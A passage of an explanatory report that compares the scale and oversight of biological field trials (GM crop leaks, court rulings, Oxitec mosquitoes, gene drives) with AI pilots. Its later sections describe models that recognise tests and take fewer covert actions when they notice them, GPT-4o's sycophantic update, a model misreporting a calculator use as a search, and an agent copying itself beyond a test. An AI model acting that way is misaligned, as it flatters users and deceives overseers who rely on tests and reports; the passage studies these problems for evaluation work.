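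Regulation 2026/1388, which covers plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, will take some plants out of this system. It came into force on 16 July 2026 and mostly applies from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Category 1 plants have changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, they fall outside the rules on genetically modified organisms, so field trials of them should no longer need Part B consent. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would have let developers obtain the verification before their first trial.

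Category 2 plants, which have more extensive changes, stay under the existing framework with some adaptations (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The reform does not cover edited farm animals or microbes. Plants with herbicide tolerance or a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (The Brussels Times, 2026) attributes this restriction to a request from the European Parliament. As with the EPA's exemption for deletions, whether a trial needs consent depends on the kind of organism, regardless of the trial's size.

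### Three trials that leaked

Creeping bentgrass, a grass for golf courses, is hard to confine because it is perennial, has light pollen and tiny seeds, and can cross with wild relatives. Scotts, a lawn-care company, developed a version with Monsanto that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts planted about 400 acres of it in central Oregon, inside a control district of roughly 11,000 acres that the state had set up to keep the grass apart from other seed crops. In 2004 Lidia Watrud and colleagues at the EPA reported that most of the cross-pollination they detected was within 2 km of the control district, but some had occurred in test plants 21 km away and in wild grasses 14 km away.

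The engineered grass became established outside the district through seeds and pollen, and people later found it in another part of Oregon, near the site of a trial in Idaho. USDA alleged that Scotts had not run a 2003 trial in a way that would keep the grass and its offspring from persisting. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $500,000, then the largest civil penalty the plant protection law allowed. USDA deregulated the grass in 2017, while it was still growing wild.

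The second leak involved rice. In August 2006 USDA announced that traces of LL601, an experimental variety in Bayer's Liberty Link series, had been found in American long-grain rice. Field trials had ended in 2001, and Bayer had never sold the variety. Regulators found no danger to health, but Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice and the EU demanded tests. USDA investigated for more than a year without establishing how the variety had got into the commercial supply. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

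In 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon noticed that some wheat had survived glyphosate. Tests showed that it was an engineered variety that Monsanto had last grown in Oregon trials in 2001 and never commercialised. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of US wheat. Investigators found the variety in only that one field and could not explain how it had got there. Monsanto settled with wheat farmers for about $2.4 million in 2014. USDA later began requiring permits for all trials of engineered wheat, which developers could previously run under a notification process.

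Wider spacing between fields might have reduced the bentgrass leak, though a buffer wide enough to stop pollen that travelled 21 km would be impractical. Distance may not have mattered for the rice and wheat, where a mix-up in storing or handling seed is at least as plausible a cause as pollen. The rice and wheat cases surfaced years after the trials had finished, so a trial's effects could long outlast the trial itself. Most of the losses fell on farmers who had not taken part in the trials.

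### Courts on exempt trials and limited planting

USDA's environmental rules treated most confined field trials as categorical exclusions. Two courts objected to how APHIS had used them.

Between 2001 and 2003, the US regulator APHIS let four organisations plant corn and sugarcane in Hawaii that had been engineered to make proteins for experimental drugs. In *Center for Food Safety v. Johanns* (2006), the court held that APHIS had broken the Endangered Species Act by not asking which of Hawaii's more than 300 endangered and threatened species might live near the sites. It also held that APHIS had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by not explaining why the trials were excluded from detailed environmental review, or whether an exception to that exclusion applied. The court ordered no further remedy against the trials, which were already over. A brief trial is hard to correct once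 it has ended, so review has to happen before it starts to be useful.

*International Center for Technology Assessment v. Johanns* (2007) concerned Scotts' trials of engineered grasses. APHIS's exclusion for small trials had an exception for confined releases involving new species or novel modifications that raise new issues. The court found no sign that the agency had considered this exception, despite substantial evidence that the trials might significantly affect the environment. It barred APHIS from processing further trials without checking whether an exception applied. Agencies could therefore keep their exclusion for small trials, but an official had to consider each trial, much as the Energy Department's form now requires for pilot projects.

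In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court considered how much use an agency may allow while a full review is unfinished. APHIS had deregulated glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa in 2005 after only an environmental assessment. Growers of organic and conventional seed feared that bees, which pollinate alfalfa, would carry the new gene into their crops. A district court ruled in 2007 that APHIS needed a full impact statement. APHIS proposed to allow planting in the meantime with restrictions such as minimum distances from seed fields. The judge refused and banned almost all new planting, though farmers could keep the roughly 220,000 acres they had already sown.

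The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the judge should not have prevented APHIS from considering a partial deregulation, since the agency might have been able to design one so narrow that it posed little risk to the growers who had sued. The justices did not decide that any partial plan would be lawful, and APHIS would still have had to justify its plan under NEPA. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, saying that the judge had reasonable doubts about whether anyone would enforce the restrictions, given the evidence that the gene had already spread to other crops.

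The majority and Stevens disagreed largely about containment. The majority thought some limits on planting could work, while Stevens pointed out that the agency had little capacity to inspect farms. APHIS finished its impact statement in December 2010 and fully deregulated the alfalfa a month later. The full review therefore changed the final decision very little but delayed it by several years, during which most growers could not plant the crop.

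### Trials without known harm, and what review costs

The leaks are a small share of all trials. A 2005 audit by USDA's inspector general found that APHIS had approved more than 10,600 applications covering over 49,300 sites. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops. Federal agencies had found no harm to human or animal health from any of them, though some had cost growers and companies a great deal. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no conclusive evidence that commercial plantings of engineered crops, which covered vastly more land than the trials, had caused environmental problems.

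This is good evidence that trials of familiar crops with familiar traits are rarely dangerous. It is weaker evidence that trials stay contained, because people found the stray rice and wheat years later and partly by luck. The inspector general's audit also found that APHIS lacked basic information about the sites it had approved, including where and how developers were testing the crops and what happened to the crops afterwards. Developers planted those 49,300 sites under rules, so their record cannot show what would have happened without rules.

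Review is expensive, though the trial stage accounts for only part of the cost. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford estimated in 2007 that complying with regulation cost about $6 million to $15 million for a new type of engineered corn. A 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, for the industry group CropLife International, put the full cost of bringing a trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. Both regulatory figures mostly cover the studies and approvals companies need to sell a crop, often in several countries.

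For a field trial, the more serious burden is usually delay. A company developing a major crop can absorb the loss of a season, but a university group working on a minor vegetable with a grant may give up. APHIS introduced notifications to address this problem, and developers used them for most trials, including the bentgrass trials in Oregon.

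## Engineered mosquitoes and gene drives

Unlike crops in a field trial, engineered mosquitoes are meant to spread. They work only if they fly off and mate with wild mosquitoes, so regulators cannot insist that none leave the site, but they can ask how long the modification will last in the wild. Some modifications die out soon after releases stop. Others include a gene drive, a genetic element that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, which scientists design to keep spreading on its own.

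### How a modification fades or spreads

An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random, so normally half its offspring inherit a modification carried on only one copy. The usual type of gene drive uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive cuts the matching spot on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that close to 100% of offspring then inherit the drive.

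While a modification is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, and the modification's frequency is multiplied by about w × (1 + c) each generation. Here w is how well carriers survive and breed compared with wild insects, and c is how often the drive copies itself, which is zero for an ordinary gene. The modification spreads if this factor is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

The table applies this to two mosquitoes made by Oxitec, a British company, and to an invented drive.

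| Modification | w | c | Factor per generation | After ten generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OX513A, which kills nearly all offspring | under 0.05 | 0 | under 0.05 | Gone |
| OX5034, which kills only daughters | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | About a thousandth as common |
| A drive that copies itself 90% of the time and costs carriers 10% of their fitness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.71 | About 210 times as common |

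These mosquitoes go through ten generations in roughly a year. The drive in the last row would spread even if carriers left only 53% as many offspring as wild insects.

A drive can therefore spread a gene that harms its carriers, and scientists hope to use this against malaria. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, has built a drive that disrupts a gene called doublesex. Females with two disrupted copies are sterile, but females with one can still breed, so most of the damage comes after the drive is common. NewsGhana reports that in cages, the number of eggs falls over the generations until the population collapses. A newer version that also produces mostly males eliminated caged populations, and no resistance appeared.

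### Oxitec's first releases

Oxitec's OX513A is a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika. Its offspring die before adulthood unless they receive tetracycline, an antibiotic the company supplies in its breeding facility. Oxitec releases males because only females bite.

The company first released its mosquitoes in the open on Grand Cayman in 2009, to see whether the males could find mates. In 2010 it released about 3.3 million males over 23 weeks on only 16 hectares (about 40 acres), and reported that the wild population fell by about 80% compared with an untreated area. Most people outside the islands heard about the trial only after it had finished, and campaigners complained about the secrecy.

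Trials elsewhere gave similar results. A trial in Panama reduced the mosquito population by 82% over 84 days, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Infobae's *Así buscan frenar el dengue en Florida sin insecticidas* (2026) reports reductions of up to 90% in treated areas of Brazil, Panama and the Cayman Islands. It also reports that mosquito numbers tend to recover within weeks or months once releases stop, which is a commercial drawback but a useful safety feature in a trial.

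### Jacobina

The largest early programme was in Jacobina, a city in north-eastern Brazil, where Oxitec and its Brazilian partners released about 450,000 OX513A males a week for 27 months between 2013 and 2015. In September 2019 Benjamin Evans, Jeffrey Powell and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that between 10% and 60% of local mosquitoes carried DNA from Oxitec's strain, depending on the sample and the criterion.

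This DNA came from the ordinary genome of the laboratory strain. The researchers did not find that the lethal gene had persisted, though many news reports gave that impression. The researchers also suggested that mixing the two populations had probably made the local mosquitoes more robust, but Oxitec and other scientists objected that nobody had tested this.

In March 2020 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal notice that readers should treat parts of a paper with caution. The editors said the data did not establish greater robustness and that the sampling could not show whether the foreign DNA would last after the releases ended. Infobae nonetheless wrote in 2026 that the Yale work had reported resistant hybrids.

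The transfer of DNA was predictable. If up to 5% of offspring survive and a company releases hundreds of thousands of males every week, some survivors will breed. The evidence of harm is weak, since the same paper found no significant difference between the strains in how easily dengue and Zika viruses infected them. But anyone who assumed that all the offspring die would not have foreseen the transfer, much as the National Institutes of Health had not considered what a few surviving ice-minus bacteria might do.

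### Key Haven and the change of regulator

At first, the FDA regulated Oxitec's mosquitoes in the United States, treating the inserted DNA as an experimental animal drug. In August 2016 it cleared a trial of OX513A at Key Haven, a residential island near Key West. The FDA based its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2016) on several facts: at most 0.2% of the released mosquitoes would be female, the males would live for about two days, and more than 95% of their offspring would die before adulthood. After the trial, the wild mosquito population would return to its earlier size.

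According to the environmental assessment behind this finding, seawater surrounds most of Key Haven, and a buffer about 500 metres wide separated the treated area from the comparison area. *Aedes aegypti* rarely flies more than 200 metres. The FDA accepted that a mosquito might leave in a car or a boat, but expected it to die within two or three days.

The FDA also declined to consider later trials, calling them "purely speculative", although it wrote in its own assessment that data from Key Haven might support an application to market the product. The omission mattered little for this trial because the insects would leave almost nothing behind for later releases to add to, but it would have been a serious gap for an insect whose effects accumulate.

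The Key Haven trial never took place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Key Haven's residents rejected it in a non-binding referendum in 2016, while voters in the surrounding county supported it, and that mosquito control officials then approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys. In 2017 the FDA handed responsibility to the EPA, reasoning that an insect sold to reduce mosquito numbers is a pesticide. Oxitec blamed the transfer for delaying the release. The company applied again in 2019 with a new strain, OX5034.

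### The Florida permit

OX5034 kills only female offspring. Males survive and pass the gene on, so each release has an effect for more than one generation, but the gene also lasts longer. EPA (2020) calls this "multi-generational effectiveness" and required the company to confirm that the gene disappeared over time.

The EPA granted a two-year experimental permit on 30 April 2020. During the comment period, 31,174 people objected and 56 were in favour, according to The Center Square's *What else could 2020 bring to Florida* (2020). The permit covered 6,240 acres in Monroe County, Florida, and 360 in Harris County, Texas, which together are 660 times the EPA's ten-acre allowance for chemical pesticides. The Federal Register notice (2020) also limits the "active ingredient", the protein that the inserted gene produces, to 0.0115 pounds, or about five grams. The trial was large by acreage and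 very small by weight, but neither measure indicates how long the gene would persist.

The more useful conditions concerned persistence. The EPA's *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies* lists them:

- Oxitec could not release mosquitoes within 500 metres of sewage works, livestock facilities or certain commercial fruit crops, where tetracycline might keep females alive.
- It had to sample the mosquito population every week.
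- If it found a single modified adult female, it had to stop all releases, spray the affected area and keep monitoring.
- After the experiment, it had to monitor until it had found no modified mosquitoes for two successive generations, and for at least ten weeks.

These stopping rules are clear because each specifies an observation and the response it requires. OpenAI published no comparable rules for the limited test of Astra's hacking functions.

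Releases began in the Florida Keys in April 2021 and continued in 2022 and 2023. Mosquitoes hatched from boxes on private land with the owners' permission. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Fact Sheet* says that the partners expected to release fewer than five million males in the 2023 season. Oxitec reported in 2022 that the gene had lasted two to three months, or about three generations, before disappearing, roughly as expected if it halves each generation. According to EPA (2022), the company had found no modified females and reported no adverse effects.

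Oxitec had also wanted to test on up to 84,600 acres in California. In March 2022 the EPA approved 29,400 acres there, extended the Florida trial to April 2024 and dropped Texas, where no tests had taken place. Oxitec later withdrew its California plans, according to *États-Unis : Oxitec demande une autorisation pour son moustique OGM* (Noisette, 2024), published by a French group critical of engineered organisms. In June 2024 Oxitec applied to sell the mosquito throughout the United States.

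That is a big step from three seasons in one county. The permit was meant to test whether the mosquitoes were effective before the company decided on a wider application, so the trial was a pilot. But outsiders have little data to judge it by. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District says the males "can reduce" local mosquito numbers and gives no percentage for Florida, though it cites a reduction of up to 96% in Brazil. Infobae reports that the company releases only selected data and that some scientists want independent review.

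The permit expired in 2024. After online claims that the government had approved new releases, EPA (2026) stated on 27 May that none were authorised in the United States. Oxitec, which announced in February 2026 that it would become Flyttr, still needs the EPA's approval to sell the mosquitoes.

### When the thing released can multiply

The EPA has already had to deal with possible spread from mosquitoes that are not genetically engineered. MosquitoMate, an American company, sells males infected with *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium. When they mate with uninfected females, the eggs do not hatch. But infected females pass *Wolbachia* to their young and can breed successfully with either infected or uninfected males, so enough of them could establish a lasting population.

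The EPA therefore concentrated on the few insects that could start a population, and allows no more than one infected female per 250,000 males. If at least 10% of the eggs or larvae at a site carry the company's strain on two consecutive visits, MosquitoMate must stop releases within three kilometres, unless it meets conditions for resuming.

Under the formula above, a trial's size is a good guide to its risk when the factor is below 1. The modified insects then dwindle, and a release ten times as large produces roughly ten times as many of them in total. If the factor is above 1, the number released mainly affects the chance that the modification takes hold. Suppose each insect has a 1% chance of starting a lasting spread. A release of 10 insects would then have about a 10% chance of starting one, a release of 100 about 63%, and a release of 500 more than 99%. Once the modification has taken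 hold, how far it spreads depends on the wild population, not on the size of the trial. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that could copy itself to computers outside a test.

Releasing very few insects would make the trial safer, but the drive would probably not become established, and the researchers would learn very little about it.

In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018), Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues used data from laboratory drives to model how few released animals might be enough to spread a drive. Other scientists had argued that resistance would protect wild populations. Resistance can arise when a cell repairs the drive's cut without copying the drive, leaving a changed sequence that the drive no longer recognises. In the models, resistance usually stopped a drive from reaching every animal, but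 even the least effective drives would probably spread widely first. Releasing a few animals was often enough to invade the local population, and very low rates of migration then carried the drive to others.

They concluded that nobody should field-test standard drives where the target species lives. Their models covered drives that alter a population, whereas Target Malaria wants to suppress one. A drive that wipes out its local hosts quickly might send out fewer migrants, and wild conditions may be harder on modified insects than laboratories are. But a drive that copies itself 90% of the time can still spread despite large losses of this kind, as the 53% figure shows. An island is also less of a barrier than it was for OX513A. The FDA could ignore a mosquito carried off in a car or boat because it would soon die, but the offspring of a mosquito with a drive could continue the spread.

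### Drives that run out

Some researchers want to make the drive temporary so that field trials can stay local. Esvelt's group proposed a daisy-chain drive, in which the parts are on different chromosomes and each part drives the next. Part C drives part B, and B drives part A, which carries the desired change. Nothing drives C, so it fades if it makes its carriers less likely to survive or reproduce. Without C, B fades too, followed by A. Adding more parts makes the drive last longer.

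A threshold drive spreads only if carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. Scientists would have to release many insects to start it, and a few migrants would normally not be enough to start it elsewhere. Releasing enough wild insects could in principle bring the share of carriers back below the threshold. *Wolbachia* behaves in a similar way, and has persisted in mosquitoes near Cairns, Australia, since scientists established it there in 2011.

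If these designs work as intended, they would make trial size informative again. The main worry about daisy chains is that DNA might move between the parts so that they drive each other in a loop, which could turn a temporary drive into a lasting one. This might be rare, but a large release gives it many chances to happen. Threshold drives depend on estimates of survival in the wild, and a threshold that is high in a cage may be lower outside.

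### Phased testing

In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but thought the potential benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. They recommended testing in phases and assessing ecological risks before any release. Noble and colleagues disagreed, doubting that a field trial of a standard drive could be controlled at all.

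The World Health Organization published the second edition of its guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes in 2021. It has four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages.
2. They run small field trials under physical or ecological confinement, for example in outdoor cages or at an isolated site.
3. They make open releases in stages of increasing size, and measure the effects on mosquitoes and on disease.
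4. After adoption, health authorities monitor how well the mosquitoes work and whether they cause harm.

Researchers need satisfactory results from one phase before starting the next. This rule and the step-by-step principle in EU law work well for insects like Oxitec's, because the trial grows only if somebody releases more insects. A drive that spreads from small numbers could pass from the second phase to the third without anyone deciding that it should. The first open release is effectively the decision to allow wide use, so the evidence needed for wide use has to be ready by then, including an assessment that covers neighbouring countries.

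This makes the laboratory phase especially important. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes Target Malaria's work as progressing from small cages to larger indoor spaces that imitate natural conditions, alongside modelling of how the modification would spread. Neither the cages nor the models reproduce the full genetic variety of wild mosquitoes, some of which might already be resistant to the modification. The case for accepting some uncertainty is that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization, so each additional year of cage studies could also mean more deaths.

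### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria dealt with this problem by starting with insects that could not spread. It planned three steps in Burkina Faso, each using a more persistent modification than the last: sterile males, then fertile males without a gene drive, and only later insects with a drive.

HotNews' *Primii țânțari modificați genetic urmează să fie eliberați în Africa* described the first plan as a release of more than 10,000 sterile males, followed by two months of monitoring. Researchers wanted to learn how long the insects lived and how far they flew, and hoped to win the trust of lawmakers and residents. On 1 July 2019 they released about 6,400 modified males in the village of Bana. Results published in 2022 showed that these survived less well and travelled less far than unmodified males. The results were useful for understanding the strain, but researchers could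 not learn from sterile males how a gene drive would spread.

The second release took place in August 2025. These males were fertile and fathered mostly sons, but they carried no gene drive, so the modification should fade over several generations. The government suspended the project within days and later terminated it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Target Malaria replied that its team had complied with national law since 2012. Ali Tapsoba, of a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because reducing mosquito populations could have unpredictable effects on the environment.

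The government could reverse its decision after the release because the modification would not last. If the mosquitoes had carried a working gene drive, closing the laboratory might not have stopped the drive from spreading, and Burkina Faso's neighbours would have been affected too.

No one has yet released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, and the Uganda Virus Research Institute is studying the male-producing strain in containment. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would be liable for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

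## How large a pilot is, and what a small one can show

Acreage can measure the size of a pesticide test, but not of a test of organisms that multiply. AI trials have no equivalent of the acre. They have at least six kinds of size, and a developer can keep one small while the others grow.

### Six measures of size

- Users are the people or firms that give the system its work. Counting firms can hide a lot, because one firm might have ten employees and another ten thousand.
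- Running copies are the instances of the system at work at the same moment. One user can start hundreds, and they all share the same faults.
- Tasks are the jobs the system does. A job for an agent can involve hundreds of separate actions, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out, so 10,000 tasks might mean a million actions.
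- Duration matters for harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing reliance on bad advice.
- Permissions are the things the system may read, change, spend or send without asking. They are hard to count, and the most dangerous one usually matters more than the total.
- People affected who are not users include anyone who receives the system's messages or depends on its decisions. They may not know that a trial is going on.

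Three invented trials show how far these measures can diverge.

| | Email drafting tool | Agent at 20 firms | Fraud checker at a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 million people | 20 firms | 12 officials |
| Copies at peak | 20,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Tasks | 5 million | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Duration | 1 week | 60 days | 1 year |
| Permissions | Shows text to the user | Reads email, edits files, runs code, writes to customers | Can hold up a payment |
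| Others affected | People who get the emails | The firms' customers and suppliers | 300,000 claimants |

A rule that exempted trials with fewer than 100 users would exempt the fraud checker but not the drafting tool, when the reverse would probably be better. A rule that exempted trials with fewer than a set number of tasks would exempt only the agent, which has the widest permissions of the three.

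Engineers who test ordinary software also have trouble with effects on outsiders. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that tests proposed changes on realistic traffic before they are merged into a program's main version. The tests are informative because the new code uses real services, but for the same reason it can affect systems that nobody meant to test. The engineers can isolate some of these services but can only monitor others, and they sometimes limit how many machines the replayed traffic can reach. A company that connects an agent to a firm's live email has much the same problem, except that the agent's messages reach people.

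The most important measure of a pilot's size depends on the harm being considered. The number of tasks is a good guide to how many ordinary mistakes to expect, while the system's permissions largely determine how bad a single mistake can be. The number of tasks also determines how much the developer can learn from the pilot.

### What 10,000 clean tasks prove

Suppose the 20 firms each give the agent 500 tasks and none of the 10,000 ends in a serious failure. If the agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tasks. If the agent did a million tasks a day after general release, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 serious failures a day.

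*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a clean trial would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability would depend on what people had reason to believe before the trial. The true rate might be far lower than 0.03%, or zero. The table gives the chance that a trial of this size would miss the problem.

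| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tasks are all clean | Failures a day at a million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 every ten days |

The pilot would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand tasks, but would probably miss one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. That may be good enough if the worst failure is a muddled calendar invitation, but not if the agent could wipe a hospital's records.

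To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would need 30 million clean tasks, 3,000 times as many as the pilot provides. The 20 firms would take about 490 years to supply them at the same pace. General release would supply them in a month, but the company wanted the evidence before deciding on general release. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver.

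### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule makes three assumptions that are doubtful for AI: the tasks are independent, later users will bring the same mix of work, and the agent will behave the same way.

Tasks from one firm tend to resemble each other. If the agent fails only when it encounters a certain old accounting program, a firm that has the program may see failures every day, while other firms will never see one. The trial then has 20 independent observations instead of 10,000. The exact form of the rule gives a bound of about 14%, so as many as one in seven future customers could have the program.

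*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, when tests are not assumed to be independent, a sceptical assessor's confidence can rise at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then peak and eventually fall towards zero. This may be because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are repeating each other. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the fall does not happen if the assessor already thinks the system may well have no faults. Its example is a simple nuclear safety system that the assessor is 70% sure is free of faults. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a large language model.

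The assumption about users fails because early customers are rarely typical. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one of every 200 tasks that involve a language it handles badly. If 1% of the pilot's tasks are in that language, the trial has about a 61% chance of showing no such errors. If the share rises to 10% after general release, the agent will make about 500 of these errors a day, well above the maximum of 300 that the bound seemed to imply. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns the safety of machine-learning components in vehicles, therefore estimates a separate failure rate for each kind of situation. A company could do the same for an agent, but each group would contain fewer tasks, so its bound would be looser. Attackers are harder to account for because they choose their requests to cause failures and, as in the GPT-5.6 preview, are unlikely to be among the first customers.

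Behaviour can change because developers keep altering their models or because the company gives the agent more permissions after a good trial. A developer has a safety reason to run many tasks with few permissions, but a pilot in which the agent could only draft payments provides little evidence about what happens when it can send them.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations in a set of 746 records. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

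The exact scores are uncertain because they depended partly on the choice of real examples. All the models tended to take conversations with Claude for real use more readily than conversations with other systems. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test or real use, so the results show what a model can detect when prompted, but not whether it would consider this unprompted.

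Other evidence suggests that some models do notice when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning and found that it considered how its overseers would judge it in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it in writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, and warns that not mentioning it is not evidence that the model is unaware.

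A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. A model can therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

Pilots have an advantage here because their tasks are real and contain fewer of the usual clues, such as exam-style questions. But a developer could reintroduce clues by mentioning a "preview" in the model's instructions, or by giving it a tool that visibly logs everything for review. None of these studies compared how models behave during a pilot and after general release, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

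### The GPT-4o update

A small trial can also miss a common problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail why the company did not catch this.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company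 had no specific test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

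The 3/n rule would not have helped, because the A/B test counted a flattering answer as a success if the user liked it. More users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal in training the update, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to produce. The trial may also have been too short. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

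OpenAI afterwards said that it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch, and would sometimes add a trial phase to get direct feedback from volunteers. The company running the 20-firm pilot should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a failure and who will look for it. If it asks only the firms, it may never hear from the customers who received the agent's emails.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

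A developer can learn more from the same number of tasks by running each one many times. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on one attempt in 500. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests where this probability is highest.

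Suppose that ten of the pilot's 10,000 tasks each had a 1% chance of ending in a serious error. The pilot would have had about a 90% chance of having no serious errors. If the company reran every task 100 times in a safe copy of the firms' systems, it would expect to see about ten. It could then expect roughly ten a day from a million similar tasks a day.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small sample, then extend it to estimate the top score among, for example, 100 times as many requests.

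Tests of this method used machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

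These results show that a small sample can reveal a risk of failures it does not contain. Unrepresentative pilot users remain a problem, because Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the sample. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from 10,000 pilot tasks to a year of general use at a million tasks a day would mean extrapolating by a factor of 36,500.

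Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, in which a new model answers recent real conversations, address the problem of representativeness more directly. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was a factor of 21, compared with roughly ten in OpenAI's shorter account. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2.

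Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Agents are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on real files and services could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

### Confidence from earlier safe operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask how likely the system is to get through its next stretch of work without a mishap, rather than asking for a bound on the failure rate that holds indefinitely. They define the confidence horizon as the amount of future work the system can do before confidence that it will avoid a mishap falls below a chosen level.

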